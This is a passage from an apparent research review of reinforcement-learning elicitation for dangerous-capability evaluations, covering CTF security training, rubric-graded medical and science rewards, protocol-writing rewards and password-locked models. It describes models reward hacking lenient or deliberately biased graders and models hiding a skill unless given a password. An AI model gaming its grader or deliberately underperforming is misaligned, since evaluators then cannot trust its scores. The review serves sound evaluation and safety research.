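| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 49.7 | 53.7 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 37.3 | 44.0 | 42.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6 | 36.8 | 42.9 | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 45.4 | 39.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

GRPO beat repeated imitation on all four models and fixed-set imitation on three. This is better evidence for RL than any comparison between the hacking studies, because the questions and checkers are the same. But GRPO's lead over fixed-set imitation averages only 3.2 points, and part of it may come from how the researchers chose which version of each model to report. They chose the GRPO versions, but not the fixed-set imitation versions, using questions that overlap with five of the final tests. They also trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be luck.

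MinervaRL combines RL with imitation to deal with sparse rewards. When none of a model's eight attempts at a question is fully correct, MinervaRL gives it the answer and prompts it to write an explanation. It then filters the explanations and uses SFT to train the model to produce the good ones without seeing the answer. This raised GRPO's score by 4.3 points on average, though by only 0.4 on Qwen3-4B. Giving GRPO 12 attempts per question instead of eight did not help Llama-3.1-8B, whose average fell to 53.9.

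As in the privilege-escalation study, much of the improvement was specific to the kinds of task the models had trained on. GRPO raised the two Llama models' scores by 16 and 27 points on those tasks, but by 3 points and less than 1 on the other tests. The Qwen models gained more on the other tests, probably because they started without any training in following instructions and had to learn how to format an answer.

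Defensive training may still affect offensive skill. Alam and colleagues tested the Llama-3.1-8B versions on exploiting vulnerable code. The released model scored 10.9, the version trained with GRPO scored zero, and the version trained with MinervaRL scored higher than the released model.

### Scores of current models

The two CTF-trained 32-billion-parameter models each solved 7 of the 40 Cybench challenges, or 17.5%. CAISI tested gpt-oss without giving it any security training, and it scored 49.5%. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 has since solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it.

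CTFs are becoming too easy to show differences between the best models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests they may be approaching saturation and recommends tests with active defenders. Harder sets still separate open models from closed ones. On one that CAISI uses, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

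For an attacker, the choice of starting model can matter more than the training. Filtered imitation raised Qwen3-32B's Cybench score by 12.5 points. Switching to gpt-oss would have raised it by about 44 points, although CAISI's test setup differs from Zhuo and colleagues'. A worst-case estimate has to start with the strongest model an attacker could download and run, and none of these academic studies tried to improve such a model.

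## Rubric rewards in medicine and science

In security training, a program can check a flag or a crash report almost instantly, but most of biology has no similar check. If a student asks why a cell culture died, several explanations may be reasonable, and two good answers may share few words. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that simply matching such answers to a reference gives unstable or uninformative rewards. Testing the advice in a laboratory would be the surest check, but even a short RL run on a small model needs thousands of scores, and each experiment can take weeks and can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice.

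Multiple-choice questions are easy to check, but they test whether a model can recognise a good answer rather than write one. To train on open-ended questions, researchers often have a language model grade the answers against a rubric.

### Writing and combining the criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions that already had reference answers. For each question, a language model read the reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria that a grader could judge without specialist knowledge. One question was whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. The rubric required the answer to choose ethanol and explain that ethanol is polar and benzene is not.

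The model that wrote the rubrics also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

"Rubrics as Rewards" tested two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divides by the total weight. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the answer and the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation shows where the points came from, but someone has to choose the weights. Implicit aggregation avoids that choice and gave better results overall, though it doesn't show why an answer got a 7 instead of an 8.

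### Comparison with simpler grading and SFT

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric | 23.9% |
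| RL, rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as rubrics that people wrote, so a team with good reference answers may not need experts to write criteria.

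RL with the best rubric beat SFT by 15.5 points, but this comparison favours RL. The test rewards answers for meeting rubric criteria, which the RL models were trained to do. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, was the grader in both training and the HealthBench tests, so a model that had learned to produce answers it rated highly would have scored well. The researchers also did not match the costs of the two methods. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't use a grader model, rubric training beat the plain 1-to-10 rating by at most 7% in relative terms.

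The score was 37.2% with or without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because a model struggles to anticipate which mistakes matter. The wording may also have contributed. They instructed the rubric writer to begin many pitfalls with "Does not mention", and one published example is worded as a criticism that the answer leaves out a risk. If a grader treated that as a criterion to meet, it would give the answer credit for leaving the risk out.

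### Two answers with the same score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that handles pitfalls explicitly. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is negative for a pitfall. The grader sets gₖ to 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and to 0 if not. The reward is

R = [sum of wₖgₖ where wₖ > 0, plus sum of |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) where wₖ < 0] / sum of all |wₖ|.

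An answer therefore earns points for including what the rubric asks for and for avoiding the pitfalls. Suppose a student asks why a routine polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA, gave no product. The rubric has three things to include and one pitfall, and two answers score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Points for answer A | Points for answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the temperature may have been too high for the primers to bind | 3 | 3 | 3 |
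| Recommends a control reaction that is known to work | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mentions that the DNA sample may have degraded | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a reagent that does not exist | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward | | 6/8 | 6/8 |

Answer A is incomplete but sound, while answer B covers everything but directs the student to a reagent that does not exist. GRPO gives both the same advantage if the grader catches the invented reagent. A grader without expertise in the field may miss it, so in practice training would probably favour B. If the grader misses it half the time, B averages 7/8. B could also contain any number of other errors without losing points, because the rubric lists only this one.

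Scaling the score differently does not separate the two answers. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive weights alone. Answer A then gets 4/6 and answer B gets (6 − 2)/6, which is also 4/6. Doubling the weight of the pitfall would separate them, with A scoring 8/10 and B 6/10 under the first formula.

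A single rubric score therefore cannot show whether a model is leaving things out or making things up. This matters in tests of dangerous capability because a plausible but made-up detail could make a long set of instructions useless. Evaluators should report errors separately from coverage.

### Undeserved credit from the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of a rising score reflected real improvement. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria for which the training grader had newly given credit and counted how many all three judges rejected.

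With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The share of new credit that the panel rejected grew during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The same difference appeared on HealthBench, where the medical model trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%. Undeserved credit grew in the same way when the weak-grader run was repeated on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger model does not seem to avoid the problem.

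The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often: they gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. In the DNA example, a careless grader might give credit for "check your controls" when the criterion asks for a control reaction known to work. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria into single ones should help with either grader.

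The panel is an imperfect standard. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 6,400 judgements, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be deserved credit that the panel was too strict to give. However, the experts judged ordinary answers from older models, and answers from a model trained against a grader could be harder to judge.

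The study shows that models exploit a weak grader, but real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the biases themselves by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the resulting reward.

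In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Natural biases are probably weaker than a bonus of this size, but a bad enough grader can evidently make a model worse than it was before training.

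The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers, because training then reinforced the two together. A run that shows no exploitation in its first few hundred steps may therefore still develop it later.

### Better rubric scores from worse answers

Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judges compare the original model with the version trained on medical questions under the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

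On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. Their average length nearly tripled. These changes would raise the reward because about 90% of the weight in the training rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. None of the criteria had a negative weight, so the part of the formula that handles pitfalls was never used.

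The largest gain in any category was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The model met 60.4% of these criteria, up from 25.6%. Adding disclaimers is a real change in behaviour but not a medical skill, and it would have no value in a test of what a misuser could learn.

An attacker would care much more about an increase in factual errors than about long-winded answers. The finding also makes HealthBench scores harder to interpret. This model's HealthBench score rose by about ten points, but judges without a rubric rated its answers to the same questions slightly lower overall than the original model's. Since HealthBench also grades with rubrics, some of the improvement Gunjal and colleagues measured could also have come from longer answers that cover more criteria.

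### How the grader changes the trained model

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) kept the rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* and changed only the grader. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately with each of five graders, using a single overall rating for each answer. On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 25.7%, and the trained versions scored between 29.6% and 33.9%. The gap between the least and most effective graders (4.3 points) was therefore about as large as the gain from training with the least effective one (3.9 points).

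GPT-4o-mini graded this test and was also one of the five training graders. To check whether this overlap distorted the results, the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, regrade the same answers. They included a version trained with the more expensive GPT-4o as its grader, and one trained with a combination of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini.

| Grader used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
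|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini combined | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% | 28.5% |

The two models trained with a single OpenAI grader lost 3.1 and 5.1 points, while no other model lost more than 2. This is what one would expect if those two had partly learned to give answers that OpenAI's models score highly. GPT-4o-mini's scores alone would have made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 look almost equally good as training graders, but the second measure put them nearly five points apart.

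Answer length also affected scores. After the model was trained with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, 97% of its answers hit a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. The trained model scored 20.8% with that limit, below the untrained model's 26.6% on the same questions, but 32.2% when allowed much longer answers. The same grader had worked well for Mahmoud and colleagues, possibly because they had it judge each criterion separately instead of giving one overall rating.

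Using two graders did not help by itself. Averaging the ratings of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini gave a model that scored 30.7%, between the scores from using each alone. The combination that reached 36.4% also gave more weight to whichever grader was more certain of its rating and ignored attempts on which the graders strongly disagreed. It ignored these attempts by setting each one's reward to the average of the rest of the group, which makes the advantage zero.

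In one of the ignored attempts, the model correctly identified a gut hormone but left out a mechanism that the rubric required. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.0 out of 5, and the DeepSeek grader gave it 2.6. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the ignored attempts in four such runs. The method seems to work mainly by discarding undeserved credit from a lenient grader.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. On a validation set, moving the threshold for disagreement slightly lowered the score from 36.5% to 23.5% in one direction and to 33.7% in the other. This erratic pattern suggests that luck in training plays a large part, and the HealthBench results appear to come from one run per setting. On GPQA Diamond, where the researchers averaged five runs, the combination's lead over the best single grader was 0.6 points and could be due to chance.

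Both graders together cost $4.46 for a full run, about a quarter as much as GPT-4o alone. Training took one hour on eight H100 chips. At least at this scale, neither an attacker nor an evaluator needs to use a single weak grader to save money.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training at the right time, but the training score may not show when that is. In a small demonstration, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow complicated instructions, using *Autorubric* to supply the reward. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. In this case, the decline showed that further training was not helping. It looks more like the result of unstable or excessive training than of the model learning to please the grader, which would have kept the reward high.

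The reported checkpoint, the best of ten, raised the score on 81 validation prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. That gain is probably too high because the checkpoint was chosen using the same prompts. When a different grader scored fresh answers, the gain was 0.023, which is small enough to be chance.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the more dangerous case in which the training grader's score keeps rising. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had a stronger grader check it every 20 steps on the hardest HealthBench questions. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training grader's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

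To fix this, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a question in that step are scored on the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then earns a reward only some of the time. Dropping similar criteria together worked better still, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion keeps rewarding the trick.

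The table shows the measured effects of this and other remedies. The tests and models differ between rows, so only the two scores within a row can be compared.

| Remedy | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger grader (Mahmoud and colleagues) | HealthBench, end of training | 27.7% | 31.6% |
| Leaving out about half the criteria (Yang and colleagues) | Hard HealthBench questions, late in training | 28.2% | 30.1% |
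| The same, in science (Yang and colleagues) | ResearchQA, late in training | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| More weight on criteria that best separate the answers (Yang and colleagues) | Hard HealthBench questions, late in training | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| Penalty for long answers (Liu and colleagues) | 1,000 HealthBench questions | 29.6% | 31.4% |
| Certainty weighting and ignoring disagreements (Liu and colleagues) | English HealthBench | 33.9% | 36.4% |

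Leaving out criteria (dropout) slows the decline but hardly raises the peak. In medicine, the best checkpoint scored 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have beaten the late average of 30.1% with dropout. In science, stopping in time would have gained about ten points. An evaluator who can use a stronger grader for occasional checks should probably use it to choose the checkpoint first, and treat dropout as an addition.

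Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find the stopping point without another grader. They show the model the rubric, have it write an answer, and compare the probability the model assigns to that answer with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, it only shows when the model stops improving on the rubric, not whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

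Other remedies change the reward itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of the grader's opinion for some criteria, checking a value taken from the answer, such as a time. Scoring an entire laboratory protocol by rules extends this approach. The method in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* scores the final answer separately to keep partial credit from making up for a wrong conclusion. Because it still adds the two scores, this works only if the final answer has enough weight.

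### Consequences for worst-case biology tests

If training on biology rubrics raises a model's score, the increase alone does not show how much the model's skill improved. The model may have learned to reason better about experiments, or to write long answers with many plausible details that the grader scores highly. Treating the whole increase as skill would exaggerate the danger.

A weak grader can also make a model look safer than it is. As in the privilege-escalation study, an earlier version of the model may be more capable than the final one, and a team that tests only the final version would miss it. A weak grader makes this more likely. An attacker could use a strong grader at little cost, since gpt-oss-120b, the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, is free to download. A worst-case run should therefore use graders at least as good as the best open-weight ones and save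 checkpoints throughout.

Human experts who had no part in the reward should judge the final test because, as with OpenAI's long-form questions, checking a grader against an expert on ordinary answers is not enough. They should compare the trained model's answers with those of a non-refusing version that had no biology training, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Both models should have the same tools and length limit. The experts should judge overall usefulness without the rubric and list factual errors separately.

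Expert time limits how precise such a test can be. If experts preferred the trained model's answer on 60 of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the result would barely rule out an even split. A team that expects a small gain from RL would need several hundred comparisons to detect it. Even these would measure the quality of written advice, not whether the advice works in a laboratory.

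## A rule-based reward for writing laboratory protocols

A laboratory protocol has more structure than most biology answers. It is a list of steps, each with an operation, materials and conditions, so a program can compare it with a reference part by part. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this structure, rather than a grading model, to train two open-weight models to write ordinary protocols. The models are Thoth, with 8 billion parameters, and Thoth-mini, with 4 billion.

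They considered a grading model too expensive because RL needs a score for every attempt. Their settings imply 15 passes through 10,219 questions with five attempts at each, or about 766,000 scores. Cost may matter less now, since the two graders in *Judging the Judges* cost under $5 for a short run, but rules still have the advantage of being more consistent.

### How the program scores an answer

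The training questions come from about 12,000 published protocols in 27 fields. GPT-5 Chat wrote the questions and reference answers, and a second model and doctoral students checked them. Thoth has to give its reasoning, a structured list of steps, the same steps in plain sentences, and safety notes. For a question about making sterile salt water, the structured reference might look like this:

| Step | Action | Object | Parameter |
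|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure | Water | 1 litre |
| 2 | Weigh | Salt | 9 grams |
| 3 | Dissolve | Salt | In the water |
| 4 | Filter | Solution | Through a sterile filter |

The program first checks the format and whether the plain sentences contain at least 95% of the details in the list. An answer that fails either check gets nothing. For the rest, the reward is

step-count score × (order score + detail score).

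The step-count score is 1 if the answer has as many steps as the reference. With a four-step reference, it falls to 0.71 if the answer is one step too long or too short, and to 0 if the difference is larger. The order score is 1 if deleting steps from one list of actions would produce the other, and 0 otherwise. For the detail score, the program pairs matching actions and compares their objects and parameters. Parameters count half as much as objects, and a step scores slightly lower if it is in a different position than in the reference.

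Applying this formula to five answers, and scaling the result so that a perfect match gets 1, gives these rewards:

| Answer | Would it work? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | Yes | 1.00 |
| Uses ten times too much salt | No | At least 0.95 |
| Leaves out the filtering | The solution is not sterile | 0.71 |
| Weighs the salt before measuring the water | Yes | 0.58 |
| Filters the solution before dissolving the salt | No | 0.58 |

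The tenfold error ruins the solution but lowers the reward by at most 5%. Weighing the salt first doesn't affect the result, yet it lowers the reward as much as filtering the solution before it is made. If the third and fourth answers came up in the same group, GRPO would favour the one that isn't sterile.

Sun and colleagues made the order score strict because a protocol with its steps in the wrong order is useless however well it reads. But the rule cannot tell which steps are free to change places. They also tried giving partial credit for order, and the resulting model matched the reference's number of steps on only 35% of questions, compared with 53% under the strict rule.

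### When the reference is wrong

The reference can also be a poor answer to the test question. One question asks how to preserve and stain clusters of cells for the microscope, but the reference has four steps and leaves out staining. Grok 4 wrote 13 steps and OpenAI's o1 wrote 19, both including staining. These models were answering the question as asked, though Sun and colleagues present their answers as overthinking. The reward formula would give both answers zero for having too many steps.

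Another question asks how to run a soil test with smaller vessels when the usual 1,800 ml vessel is missing. The reference calls for measuring out 1,800 ml of water and transferring it to another container, but a smaller vessel could not hold that much. Two examples don't show how common such faults are, but these two got through both rounds of checking.

One alternative is to train a model to find errors without a reference. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) built such a checker in *BioPRM*, partly from Sun and colleagues' protocols. They note that a protocol can differ from a reference and still be valid. In its test, their checker found 70% of the faulty steps, and 85% of the steps it flagged were faulty. It did much better than the general-purpose models they tried.

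However, the researchers created the errors with the help of language models, so the checker may do worse on naturally occurring mistakes. It would also be open to reward hacking if used as a reward.

A model can also hack a reward based on fixed rules. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) describes a similar rule-based reward for chemistry. The model's developers worried that it would favour the types of step that earned credit most easily, so they added a correction.

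### What SFT and RL each added

Thoth started as Qwen3-8B and Thoth-mini as Qwen3-4B. Sun and colleagues trained both first on protocol text, then with SFT on about 298,000 examples, and finally with RL using GRPO. They tested the models on about 600 questions from 400 separately processed protocols.

| Model | Same number of steps | Same actions in the same order | Average of nine measures |
|---|---|---|---|
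| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.7% | 29.1 |
| Thoth-mini | 52.7% | 25.3% | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 11.2% | 34.3 |
| Thoth | 53.0% | 25.5% | 52.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.8% | 17.7% | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.7% | 21.4% | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 24.0% | 48.4 |
| o3 | 24.1% | 15.4% | 41.8 |
| GPT-5 | 18.8% | 11.4% | 32.8 |

Five of the nine measures compare the answer's structure with the reference's, and four compare the wording. RL raised the structural measures by 11.1 points on average and the wording measures by 4.2. Averaged over all nine, RL contributed about 8 of the 17.8 points that Thoth gained over Qwen3-8B, and the two earlier stages contributed the rest.

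This split probably overstates RL's contribution. The structural measures are close to the reward, so RL trained the model on nearly what the test measures. Only 17% of the SFT examples came from the same collection of tasks as the test, and Sun and colleagues did not try using the compute for RL on more SFT instead.

Another of their experiments shows that the models improved at whatever the reward measured. When they rewarded similar wording instead, the model's score on BLEU, a wording measure, rose from 43.6 to 45.5, but the share of answers with the right number of steps fell from 53.0% to 44.5%.

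Sun and colleagues call the structural measures "executability", but they did not have anyone carry out the protocols. The ranking of the other models also suggests that the test measures something narrower than executability. GPT-5 scored below the untrained Qwen3-8B, and o3 scored below the older GPT-4o, even though o3 had beaten expert baselines on most of OpenAI's biology tests. The most likely reason is that newer reasoning models write longer answers than the references.

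The questions also give the model a list of permitted actions, which includes every action in the reference. For protocols with at least four actions, the researchers added up to four irrelevant actions to the list. Even with this hint, which an attacker would not have, Thoth reproduced the exact sequence of actions in only 10% of these longer protocols.

Thoth gained an average of 10.9 points over Qwen3-8B on three other science benchmarks that do not use this reward, so the training taught it more than a format. Sun and colleagues do not report how much of that gain came from RL.

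### Modifying real protocols

Scientists adapt existing protocols more often than they write new ones. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) at Benchling, whose software scientists use to record experiments, compared published protocols with the versions that users had modified. They turned these adaptations into a test with 149 tasks from 96 protocols. Many of the tasks ask the model to check a plan, interpret a result or decide what to record, whereas ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench ask about errors.

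At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task and its weighted rubric. The nine models could search the web and made ten attempts at each task. GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers, giving each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points. To check these grades, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 regrade the answers to 20 tasks. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Average, all tasks | Best of ten attempts, all tasks | 20 tasks, graded by GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 tasks, graded by Claude Opus 5 |
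|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% | 55.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 45.7% | 62.8% | 43.2% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% | 46.5% | 51.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 36.9% | 54.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The best open-weight model scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 received zero for the 4% of its answers that were misformatted. Excluding those answers, its average would have been about 47.7%.

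The best-of-ten scores overstate what a user would get, because the grader uses the rubric to pick the best answer. In a CTF, an attacker can tell from the flag which attempt worked, but someone with ten versions of a protocol has to recognise the best one or try them out.

The two graders gave the same mark 81.2% of the time and differed by at most one point 99.95% of the time. On a three-point scale, the second figure means only that one grader almost never gave full marks where the other gave none. Claude Opus 5 was more lenient, giving an average of 47.1% across all nine models, compared with 41.4% from GPT-5.6 Terra. Sivakumar and colleagues report no significant difference between the graders, but their 95% interval for the gap is 3.8 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero.

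The graders ranked the models almost identically, so the test is better for comparing models than for measuring any one model's capability. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it with one grader and above it with the other. As a grader, Claude Opus 5 also raised its own score by 10.6 points, more than it raised any other model's, which may mean it favours answers like its own.

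Without human scores for comparison, nobody knows whether a typical scientist would score higher or lower than 59%. The researchers also chose difficult tasks, so a model may do better on everyday adjustments.

Singhal writes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that the models' answers often sounded sensible but ignored how experiments behave. For example, the models took a measurement at face value without considering calibration, or treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't. Singhal expects RL on tasks like these to help, although Benchling has a commercial interest in supplying such tasks.

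### From written answers to laboratory work

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) argues that a protocol-writing system should produce workflows that people can carry out and test, as well as plausible text. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes such a test, run with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio on a routine cloning method that inserts a harmless gene into bacteria. GPT-5 proposed changes to the method, scientists carried them out, and the results of the main experiments went back to the model for the next round. The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

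The same model, or a closely related one, had scored below an untrained 8-billion-parameter model on Sun and colleagues' test. The most effective single change was a handling step that scientists usually avoid because they consider the cells fragile. A reward for matching a standard protocol would have penalized this step. A low score on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model could not help in a laboratory.

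Rewards from real experiments would avoid this problem, but OpenAI's project shows how slow and noisy they would be. It tested only 57 variations, each cycle took one or two days, and many of the best results shrank when the scientists repeated the experiments.

Written tests can also make a model look more useful than it is, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, so the trial showed no sign of the advantage that the models' strong benchmark scores might suggest. But so few people succeeded that the trial could not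 rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success.

The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For cloning, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones may help more. Even if RL greatly improved a model's score on a written protocol test, finding out how much more a novice could do with it would require novices to try the work with and without the trained model.

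## Password-locked models and the recovery of a known capability

A model that scores 30% on a security test after weeks of training may have reached its limit, or better training might have raised its score to 50%. Nobody knows the true ceiling of a real model, so nobody can say how much of its ability an elicitation method missed. This is one reason OpenAI's flat cybersecurity result is hard to interpret.

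*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) avoids the problem by using models whose full capability can be measured. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a certain phrase, the password, and poorly otherwise. The researchers scored each model with the password, then trained it without the password and checked how close it came to that score.

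### Measuring recovery

The password-locked models were trained with SFT on two sets of examples. Prompts with the password came with good answers, and prompts without it came with answers from a much weaker model. The finished model could do the task, but without the password it imitated the weaker model, which mostly couldn't.

The share of the hidden skill that training brings back is

recovery = (score after training − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

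Suppose a locked model solves 10% of programming problems without the password and 45% with it. If training raises the score without the password to 38%, it has recovered 28 of the 35 percentage points that the lock hid, or 80%.

The researchers used four main tasks, with separate problems for locking, for recovery training and for the final test.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Source of good demonstrations |
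|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining a mistake in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's explanations of mistakes it had inserted |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | The answer key |

These models are small and old by current standards. The team also kept only programming problems that GPT-4 could solve, so it always had good demonstrations for that task.

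### Recovery from demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tried SFT on between 1 and 512 good demonstrations for the three tasks with long answers, and a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. MMLU needed a few hundred, probably because a correct answer letter carries much less information than a full solution. Putting correct examples in the prompt, without training, did not raise scores.

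The trained models came close to the ceiling on writing code, mathematics and MMLU, but stayed well below it on explaining mistakes, however many demonstrations they were given. The ceiling for explaining mistakes came from a model that the team had improved with RL, which worked better on this task than SFT on the reference explanations. The locked model nearly matched this ceiling when the team used the RL-trained model's explanations as demonstrations.

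Weak demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' capability. When the team trained the models on answers from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes, they outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below the ceiling, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The same concern applies to anyone testing the strongest open-weight model, because they may have only weaker models' answers to train it on.

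With 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, the model recovered its ability in the other branches too, even when the team had locked each branch with a different password.

### Recovery from scores alone

For the RL experiments, the team assumed that they had no good demonstrations but that a checker could tell right answers from wrong ones. In the simplest method, expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems once each, and the team used SFT to train it on the best 64 attempts. They repeated this for 50 rounds, each time using new attempts from the updated model.

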